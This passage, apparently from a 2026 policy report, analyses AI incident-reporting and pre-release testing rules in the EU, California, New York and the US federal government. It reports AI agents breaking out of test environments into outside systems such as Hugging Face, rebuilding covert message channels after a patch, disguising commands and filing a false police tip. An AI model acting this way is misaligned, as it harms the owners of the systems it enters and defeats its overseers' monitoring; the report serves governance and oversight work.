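A second uncertainty in the EU is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has raised this question. OpenAI's technical report stated that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

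The argument against coverage combines three definitions, which Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, sets out:

1. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
2. A provider is someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
3. Placing a model on the market means making it available for distribution or use in the EU for the first time.

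On this reading, a company that never sells a prototype is not its provider, so it would have no duty under Article 55 to report what the prototype did, however serious the harm.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also on Lawfare, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives her position some support. It exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own, so the exclusion for research models remains a serious obstacle to her argument.

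There may be an easier way to show that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. If the research model's role was only the "broadest", other models also took part. OpenAI would have had to report the breach if one of those models was already on the EU market and the breach counted as a serious incident. This argument would not apply to an incident that involved only a prototype, such as the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model.

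The exclusion makes sense when an experimental model stays on the laboratory's own computers. It is harder to defend when the model is an agent that can reach the internet, because the owner of a server it enters suffers the same harm whether or not the model is for sale. Andrš considers the question especially important because companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI, often internally. A developer could keep its most capable model for that purpose and never release it.

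California's law applies to unreleased models but requires a report mainly after death, injury or enormous damage, while the EU's law applies to much smaller harms but may not cover unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased research model and its known damage was modest, so it came close to falling outside both laws' reporting requirements.

### The case for reporting near misses

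In September, the research organisation GovAI recommended that governments expand mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing reporting laws have important gaps, because the public learned of the recent incidents in other ways.

The recommendation to cover training and internal use explicitly would matter most in the EU, where it would settle the dispute about unreleased models. It would change little in California, where the law already covers those models. The recommendation to report near misses would matter in both places, because an incident would no longer have to cause harm to be reportable.

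But "near miss" has more than one meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term for an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. By that standard, the German wiki was at most a near miss, since nobody has shown that it did harm. Under the October guidance from the US agencies, it was a full control incident, because agents had already broken their limits. A law that required reports of "near misses" without specifying what nearly happened would leave companies to choose between these meanings. The same paper found that "AI incident" still had no consensus definition in July 2025.

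The argument for reporting near misses comes from older industries, where, for example, an airline can learn from a near collision without waiting for a crash. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels for lesser events. The argument is fairly strong for AI agents. An outside expert who had read a report of the package-store outage at OpenAI in early July might have asked, before the attack on Hugging Face, how the agents were communicating and whether they could start again. But the expert would have had only a few days to ask, so a report would have helped only if someone had read it at once.

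The EU's code of practice already has a limited near-miss system. Hennis notes that the AI Act does not mention near misses, but three parts of the code do. Signatories use information about near misses to identify systemic risks, to decide whether to reassess their safety framework, and to update the report on a model. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, a serious incident report can also include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. Signatories must therefore pay attention to near misses, but the AI Office may not hear about them until after a serious incident.

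### The cost of over-reporting

The objection to a lower threshold is that important reports could get lost among trivial ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, wants "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Most near misses give a potential victim nothing to act on. An agency that received thousands of these reports would need staff to sort them and might be slower to notice one that described a live intrusion.

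CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, shows how hard it is to set the threshold for reporting. It starts from the usual federal definition of an incident but excludes near misses, which are events that imminently but do not actually endanger information or systems. It also limits the reporting duty to "substantial" incidents and leaves CISA to specify which incidents qualify.

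Under CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, an incident would be substantial if it led to any of four results: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations; a disruption of business or services; or unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud company. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Business groups and several members of Congress objected that it covered too many organisations and too many events. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and postponed it to May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

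This history is only a partial guide to AI. The state AI laws apply to few developers, so a regulator could talk to each of them about doubtful cases. But each developer runs a great many agents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins. If a near-miss rule had covered one transcript in 100,000, the company would have had to report about 4,800 events.

Many of those events would share a cause, so legislators could reduce the number by defining a near miss as a failed safeguard rather than as a single run. Anthropic's misconfigured test machines would then count as one near miss, however many runs they hosted. The report would explain why the machines were online and how many runs the fault affected. Other developers would need the same information to check their own tests.

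A wider definition could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to search old records, and a company that never searches has little to report. California's reporting duty begins when a company discovers an incident, so adding near misses to the law without requiring companies to monitor their agents would burden the most careful developers most.

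A simpler rule for full incidents would require a report of any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whatever the damage. A developer can often establish this from its logs, without estimating injuries or catastrophic risk. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare portal incident and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Companies have disclosed few enough of these incidents that an agency could read every report. The rule would miss the visa applications and the false police tip, because the models used forms open to the public. To cover those as well, a regulator would need something closer to the agencies' definition of a control incident, including a workable test of what is "significant".

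The entry-based trigger would give security officials most of what they need, because reports would identify a victim and a weakness that someone can repair. Near misses are more useful to policymakers, who can look for patterns across many cases. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes a register of near misses. The Australian AI Safety Institute would maintain it and publish recurring lessons, while existing regulators could set reporting thresholds for their own sectors. A health regulator could then treat a stray query to a hospital database more seriously than a retail regulator would treat one to a shop's database. But a general-purpose agent can query both databases unintentionally in the same test, and its developer would then have to apply each sector's definition of a reportable incident to the same failure.

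## What happens after an incident is reported

Once an event meets a legal definition, the developer has to report it within a set time. The Frontier Model Forum says people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response at this stage, and warns that this produces mechanisms that suit none of the three. The owner of a server that an agent has entered needs a short warning within hours, while a legislature needs a full explanation but can wait months for it.

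### Deadlines, recipients and contents

According to Fischer and Presta, the state laws set deadlines of three or 15 days. The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", which the EU's code of practice translates into fixed numbers of days. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's text, and the entries marked "likely" below are inferences from that similarity.

| Regime | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | What becomes public |
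|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency | Date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | An anonymised annual summary from 2027; individual reports are exempt from the public records law |
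| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | When the developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | Likely the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Likely the same as in California | Likely an annual summary |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from 2027) | When the developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | Likely the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Likely the same as in California | Likely an annual summary |
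| EU code of practice | When the provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response, and what it recommends authorities do | No routine publication |

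The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields match the code's commitment on serious incidents, and providers can use the template to show that they comply with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The EU code separates the first warning of an incident from the later explanation better than California's law does. A signatory first sends the basic facts, then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the signatory sends a final report with a root cause analysis. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to, so a developer could comply with one short description written before it knew what had gone wrong.

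A report can also be on time but contain too little information. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient.

Neither California's law nor the EU code requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. Data protection laws often require notice of a breach, but mainly from the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the breach. California officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but not to the private company whose network was entered. The lack of a requirement to notify the victim is the largest security gap in these rules, because usually only the victim can change the stolen passwords.

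### When detection is slow

Every deadline in the table starts only when the developer learns of an incident, so an incident can go unreported for months without breaching one. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic detected it on 28 September, and the police say they learned of the incident on 7 October.

The tip was not a critical safety incident, but its dates show how the reporting deadlines would have applied. Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have missed a 72-hour deadline, which expired on 1 October, by six days, but would have met California's 15-day deadline of 13 October with six days to spare. Even a report sent on the day of discovery would have come after 72 days without notice, and California's deadline would have allowed 87 days.

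A legislature can't sensibly count the reporting deadline from the event itself, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It could instead require developers to check their agents' logs at fixed intervals. With a weekly check and a 72-hour deadline, the longest lawful delay would be about ten days if the check caught the event. A check could miss it, as Anthropic's first search of its records in July missed a break-in from January.

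An easier change would be to require every report to give both the date of the incident and the date the company discovered it. SB 53 requires only the first. Unless the state's form also requires the second, officials cannot tell from a report whether the company met the deadline or how long it took to notice the incident.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

In October a White House task force demanded faster notice than any of these laws requires. President Trump had formed the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, at the end of September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.

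On 9 October, after Anthropic had told the government about the visa applications, the force's leaders issued a statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. The leaders said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. They called this process "not optional" and said the force would not tolerate delayed notification. The force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations, and to help anyone its models had harmed.

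Some news reports treated this as a new legal requirement. Axios called it a "mandate" in its headline, and *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) described notification as mandatory for all AI companies. Both also noted that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. The statement cites no statute or regulation. It mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the September accord. Courts are unlikely to enforce that accord, and none of its four layers of control requires developers to report incidents to the government. A White House task force cannot fine a private company on its own authority. An agency could do so only if Congress gave it the power, and Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly requires such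 reports.

A cautious company would probably still report incidents, because the force's leaders have other powers. Within days of the accord, Ferguson's FTC had raised the threat of legal action over the safety of AI products (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). But the statement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline more exact than "immediately", or list what a report should contain, so two companies that both meant to comply could report quite different things.

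The task force began to fill these gaps on 15 October, when it held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

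Michael took on the job of building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system would cover more than the agencies' definition of a control incident, since a jailbreak is something a person does to a model. Stan adds, citing Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

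A system designed at the Pentagon could quickly warn network defenders. Its value to legislators will depend on whether they see the reports, or at least the patterns in them.

The reporting system was still being planned in mid-November. At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes the standards as possible approaches, not an adopted rule. At the same meeting, officials recommended that agencies ease their liability policies for companies that report. Eastland calls this a turnaround from October, when the task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences.

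### What the federal key practices ask for

The most detailed federal instructions are voluntary. On 16 October, the day after the force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their *Key Practices*, which are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA and its partner agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations that use the technology to adopt them.

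Four of the ten practices concern preparation and detection. The other six describe what to do after a company detects an incident:

1. Collect, retain and analyse evidence.
2. Mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity.
3. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
4. Coordinate with affected parties.
5. Notify the government.
6. Share information publicly.

A company can send the first warning to victims while it is still analyzing the incident. If it finished each step before starting the next, the warning would come too late. OpenAI made roughly this mistake with the Medicare portal, when it held back its preliminary findings until its investigation was complete.

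According to Hoefer, the guidance asks companies to reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and write an after-action report. It also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Tamper resistance matters more for agents than for most software because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had disguised their commands. A log kept by a separate system, where the agent can't alter it, would be better evidence than the agent's own record.

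As one preparatory practice, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that a company discards after a task, so that agents have fewer places to leave messages or tools for one another. But discarding a machine also destroys any evidence the agent left on it, so a company that follows this advice needs to copy the logs, and ideally the contents of the disk, to separate storage first.

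Companies should also set up channels in advance so that victims and other outsiders can report an incident or send information about one. A hospital's security team that saw strange traffic from a developer's test network would then have somewhere to send its evidence. Organizations that companies notify need a good channel too. For example, OpenAI's notice to Services Australia went to a public inbox that staff opened once a day.

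The agencies still have technical details to settle. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists collecting evidence, sharing information and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

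### Investigation, evidence and repair

A report contains only the developer's account of its own failure. On 18 September, GovAI, which also wants wider definitions, recommended several ways to check that account and act on it.

The first is an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require one, even though OpenAI notified the authorities about the Hugging Face incident. METR's voluntary investigation showed the value of outside investigators by correcting OpenAI's explanation of what the agents were trying to achieve. But the scope METR agreed with OpenAI left out related incidents. If a law required the investigation, a public body could set the scope and decide which redactions were justified. The law would also need a clear threshold for when to investigate, because few people are qualified to do this work.

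Investigators need data, so GovAI also wants governments to specify what developers must preserve. Anthropic's follow-up assessment supports this. The company could rerun the Mythos 5 break-in only because it still had the transcript and the model. Without them, it might never have revised its early view that the break-ins were mainly operational failures. A useful rule would therefore cover the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and network settings, the text it wrote, and the results its commands returned.

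Requiring developers to keep evidence of an incident can reduce victims' privacy. When an agent reads a stranger's database, the records it retrieves end up in the developer's logs. The developer has to keep some of that material as evidence and restrict access to it, even among its own staff. The EU code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. A law could let them delete personal data sooner, once investigators have recorded what kind of data the agent took and how much.

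More reliable agent attribution would help victims find out whose agent they are dealing with. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

An agent could be traced if it attached an identifier to its requests, or if its developer registered the network addresses from which it operates. Both methods would work well for agents that stay on their assigned machines, but an agent that had escaped and was using someone else's server and password might have neither an identifier nor a registered address. Requiring developers to search their logs would probably be more reliable in such cases. A victim would supply times, addresses and a sample of the commands, and each large developer would have to check for a match within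 a day or two.

Under GovAI's last recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check that they had done it, and other companies would learn the lessons. OpenAI's repair of its package store in early July shows why the check matters. The agents rebuilt their message board within days, since the patch had closed one route without removing their reason to look for others. Before training resumed, an outside reviewer might have asked for a test of whether the agents would still look for other routes.

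Sharing lessons could prevent some incidents. Anthropic and Meta both had break-ins during tests that the contractor Irregular ran in misconfigured environments. After the first discovery, a notice could have told every developer that used outside test environments to check whether their machines were online, without naming the victim or describing the attack.

### Candour and liability

Hoefer points out that a frank account of the failure, and of how much engineers knew, helps others avoid repeating it but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company that wrote the report.

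A full report on OpenAI's package store would state that staff knew by 6 July that agents had compromised it, and that training resumed before the attack on Hugging Face. Another developer could learn from this to look for new channels after closing an old one, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the attack was foreseeable. Companies respond to this risk by writing less down. After ordinary hacks, many have lawyers direct the investigation so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, which also makes the findings harder to share with other defenders.

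Publishing a report adds a security risk, because the report may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed or that other companies share. Careful timing can solve most of this problem. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely information may be shared. Red limits it to named recipients, amber to the recipient's organisation and sometimes its clients, and green to the wider professional community, while clear allows sharing with anyone. A developer could send the victim a red notice on the first day, send other developers a green one once the victim had fixed the weakness, and then publish an account. However, the labels depend on trust and would not stop a court from ordering disclosure.

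California's confidentiality rule has a similar limit. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through a records request. But the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, can still see the reports, so developers still have reason to fear a penalty.

CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, protects reports much more strongly. It exempts them from freedom of information requests and bars their use as evidence in court. It also generally stops agencies from taking enforcement action based on information they obtained only through a report. These protections extend to documents a company created solely to prepare the report. They do not cover original evidence such as server logs or engineers' emails, so a victim can still sue and use that evidence to prove its case.

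This division seems sensible for AI incidents too. The company can explain what happened without its explanation being used against it in a lawsuit, and the facts remain available to a court. CIRCIA will do little for AI developers, since it covers them only if they operate critical infrastructure. Its reporting rules were also unfinished in late September, when Poireault (2026) wrote in *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that key details remained uncertain.

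The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects more companies but covers less information. It protects them only when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures with other organisations or the federal government. The address of a server that an agent attacked and the flaw it exploited would probably count as indicators. An explanation of how training had rewarded the behaviour probably would not, although other developers would learn the most from it. The law is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 under an extension approved on 2 September, according to EconoTimes.

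Governments can also encourage candour by sending reports to a body that has no power to punish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies. In American aviation, for example, NASA has no authority over pilots but has long collected their confidential reports of safety problems and removed identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

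California's decision to send reports to its Office of Emergency Services fits this model fairly well, because that office cannot sue a developer. New York's new office can fine companies over their disclosure statements, so developers may be more guarded with it. Singer and colleagues say that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. An office that receives franker reports will have better information to triage.

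GovAI proposes going further by testing safe harbours, which limit how others can use a company's own report against it. The White House moved in this direction on 12 November. An administration official who spoke anonymously to Eastland said the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, because older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, puts more emphasis on banks, energy companies and emergency services, saying the task force wants them to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

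This is a recommendation to federal agencies, so it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Even the agencies could act later, because the usual time limit for seeking a federal civil penalty is five years. A company that reported in December 2026 could face action over the same events in 2028, unless the agency had promised not to use the report. A company's lawyers would therefore be right to give the recommendation little weight. Protecting companies from federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs would require an act of Congress.

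A statutory safe harbour would also need conditions. It could protect only prompt and complete reports, exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and require the company to have warned the victim first. Full immunity for the incident would go too far, because an organisation whose database was damaged by an AI agent would then have to bear the loss to encourage better reporting by the developer.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and publishes its findings, but Congress has barred lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. Under this compromise, the public learns what happened, and people seeking compensation have to prove the cause from other evidence. An independent investigator of AI incidents, like the one GovAI wants, could work under the same rule.

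*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a private alternative in the form of a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce standards, have peers review incidents and pool money for safety research. Frontier developers would pay for one another's failures, so each would have a financial reason to demand a frank account from the others. They are also close competitors, though, and a report that reveals how a company trains its agents is commercially sensitive even when it exposes no fault. The insurer could keep such reports confidential, but then the public and legislators would see little of what it learned.

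## Required evaluations and their power to stop a release

Testing a model before release might prevent a failure that an incident report could only describe afterward, provided someone acts on a bad result. Proposals for mandatory testing often fail to separate four questions: who runs the test, what they test, who sees the result, and what happens if it is bad. If a test finds that a model can break into a power station's control systems, the outcome could be a paragraph in the developer's own report, a private warning from a government laboratory, or an order that keeps the model off the market, depending on the rules.

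No US law in force requires a government test before a model goes on sale. One of the most detailed proposals for such a test is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by the developer OpenAI. It is dated 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order that made federal review voluntary.

| Rule | Who tests | What they test | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
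|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | The public, in summary | The developer decides |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027 and 2028) | The developer; in Illinois an independent auditor also checks key disclosures | Largely as in California | The public, in summary | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act, provider's duty | The provider | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | The AI Office | The provider must reduce the risk |
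| EU AI Act, Commission's power | The AI Office or independent experts | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks | The Commission | The Commission can seek changes, restrict sales or have the model withdrawn |
| OpenAI's proposal | The federal testing centre | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | The public, through the developer | The centre makes recommendations; the developer decides |

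### Self-assessment and audits in the states

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Each developer chooses its own tests and decides which scores indicate too much danger.

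The law can still punish some bad decisions. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold on a pathogen test. If it releases such a model anyway, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company promised only to take the score into account, there is probably no violation. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to be vague even though the law relies on their promises.

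Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". They list stronger evaluation and assessment among the state's unfinished tasks, so verification is the less developed part of the approach.

New York came closest to a ban on dangerous releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped the prohibition when they replaced the text.

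Illinois went further than the other two states in checking what companies report. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), says in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the state requires independent verification of key disclosures. An auditor could discover that a company had reported 200 tests but run only 20. Judging whether 200 tests were enough is harder, and an audit against the company's own framework need not include that judgment.

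An audit can find faults in the test environment that no model's score could reveal. An auditor who inspected Anthropic's test machines, for example, might have found that they were connected to the internet.

### The Commission's power to evaluate and restrict a model

In the EU, too, providers run the first tests. The AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Companies that signed the code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model, but they do not need the office's approval to release it.

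Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test a model itself. *Article 92* of the Act allows this when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or when the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt such a test. The panel's 60 independent experts started work in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

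An evaluation would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates the model.
2. The Commission requests access to the model, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
3. Officials or independent experts test the model.
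4. If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it.
5. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that the provider restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets evaluators ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask to inspect and modify the model's state while they use it, and their access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees. METR had to negotiate the scope of its Hugging Face investigation with OpenAI, but the Commission can set the terms of its own evaluations.

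The regulation also gives the Commission the strongest power in the table to stop a release. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

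The second condition matters because a frightening test result is not in itself an infringement. Suppose a provider tested its model thoroughly, reported that the model could attack power grids, and added safeguards that seemed reasonable. The Commission might consider the model too dangerous to sell but struggle to show that the provider had broken a rule. It would then have to use Article 93, probably after a full evaluation, while the model remained on sale. If the provider had published the weights, a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

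Officials therefore have to notice a danger and act quickly with a small staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Mythos, before the August powers took effect.

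The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly as evaluators, but it must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard against bias, though many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them.

Restricting an American model would also have political consequences. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

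### OpenAI's proposal for a test without a veto

OpenAI's framework would first give the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

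On 18 June Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary under the same title. She argues that "mandatory" here comes closer to "advisory", and describes the proposed centre as a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.)

A developer that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and, if the model later caused severe harm, possible liability. Khan thinks these pressures could work for most of the framework but are weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. She also accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's product is a legitimate aim. A veto without rules on evidence and appeal could make episodes like the June export controls on Fable 5 routine.

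OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the government should test their models, but they disagree about whether it should be able to block a release. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposes testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Khan. The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

OpenAI's framework includes one commercial penalty for skipping the test. Federal agencies would not be allowed to use a frontier system on government-owned devices unless it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would therefore still need an evaluation, even if the centre's deadline had passed. But the framework does not bar agencies from using a model that received a bad result.

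The proposal predates the summer's break-ins and would have missed some of them. Its main test comes before public release, so it would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, and neither would the voluntary federal review. It requires incident reports only for deployed models. Regular technical assessments by certified outside organisations would come closer to covering such cases, since they would examine powerful models in internal use and how well the company monitored them. Few such organisations exist. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself sooner than it could build a private industry to do them.

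There are also no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants the centre to develop the methods with the companies whose models it will measure. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark effectively decides what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute expertise but leave the final wording to the public body, with published methods and independent validation.

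### When a testing deadline stops working

The usefulness of a test with an automatic release date depends on how fast the centre works. A simple queue with assumed numbers shows how quickly it could fall behind. The centre has three teams, and each takes 30 days to test one model at a time. The law gives the centre 45 days from submission, so a test must start within 15 days to finish on time.

In the long run, the centre can keep up only if

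(days per test) ÷ (days between submissions) ≤ number of teams.

If a model arrives every 12 days (about 30 a year), the left side is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, so three teams can start every test immediately. If a model arrives every eight days (about 46 a year), the left side is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75, so the queue grows.

| Model | Submitted | Test starts | Test ends | Days from submission to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
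| 1st | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 |
| 4th | Day 24 | Day 30 | Day 60 | 36 |
| 7th | Day 48 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 42 |
| 10th | Day 72 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 48 |

The tenth model's test still has three days to run when its deadline arrives on day 117, and the developer may then release the model. If the centre kept finishing late tests, every later model would miss its deadline too. If it instead skipped models it could not finish in time, it would test about four in five. A fourth team would prevent both problems.

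Submissions may also arrive in bunches. Even if the average were only 30 a year, six models submitted on the same day would be too many for three teams, which would finish the last three tests on day 60. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A 15-day extension would give the teams enough time to finish all six tests. With a steady flow of one model every eight days, however, it would only postpone the first missed deadline from the 10th model to the 19th, so a lasting shortage requires more testers or fewer tests.

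Five developers would each have to submit about nine models to reach 46 a year. This is plausible if every new version counts, since Anthropic announced at least seven models or variants between April and November 2026. OpenAI's framework calls for clear thresholds for retesting later versions. A high threshold would shorten the queue but could let a developer make, without retesting, a series of small improvements that add up to a dangerous one.

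Real testing bodies have worked more slowly than the one in the example. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, or about 15 a year. Khan estimates that a bill drafted in the House implies roughly $100 million a year for the American centre. She expects specialist staff and secure computers to be the main constraints, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. The centre would need to recruit from the companies it evaluates, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest and on staff moving between the centre and those companies.

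If Congress displaced state laws before the centre could do this work, there would be a period with no working state rules or federal test. Khan considers this gap the most serious danger in how OpenAI's plan orders its steps.

### Testing dangerous abilities safely

More testing could also cause more incidents. Bastians and Herbosch point out that the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The break-ins by Anthropic's models also began during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Bad luck and poor configuration partly caused these incidents, but some of the risk comes from the purpose of the tests.

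To learn the most a model can do, testers have to weaken its refusals and remove its filters, as OpenAI did, and then give it tools and a target to attack. Testing with the safeguards on is safer and shows what an ordinary customer could do, but it reveals little about what someone who stole the weights or jailbroke the model could do. Under OpenAI's framework, the centre would assess both capabilities and safeguards, so it would also need to run the more dangerous tests without safeguards.

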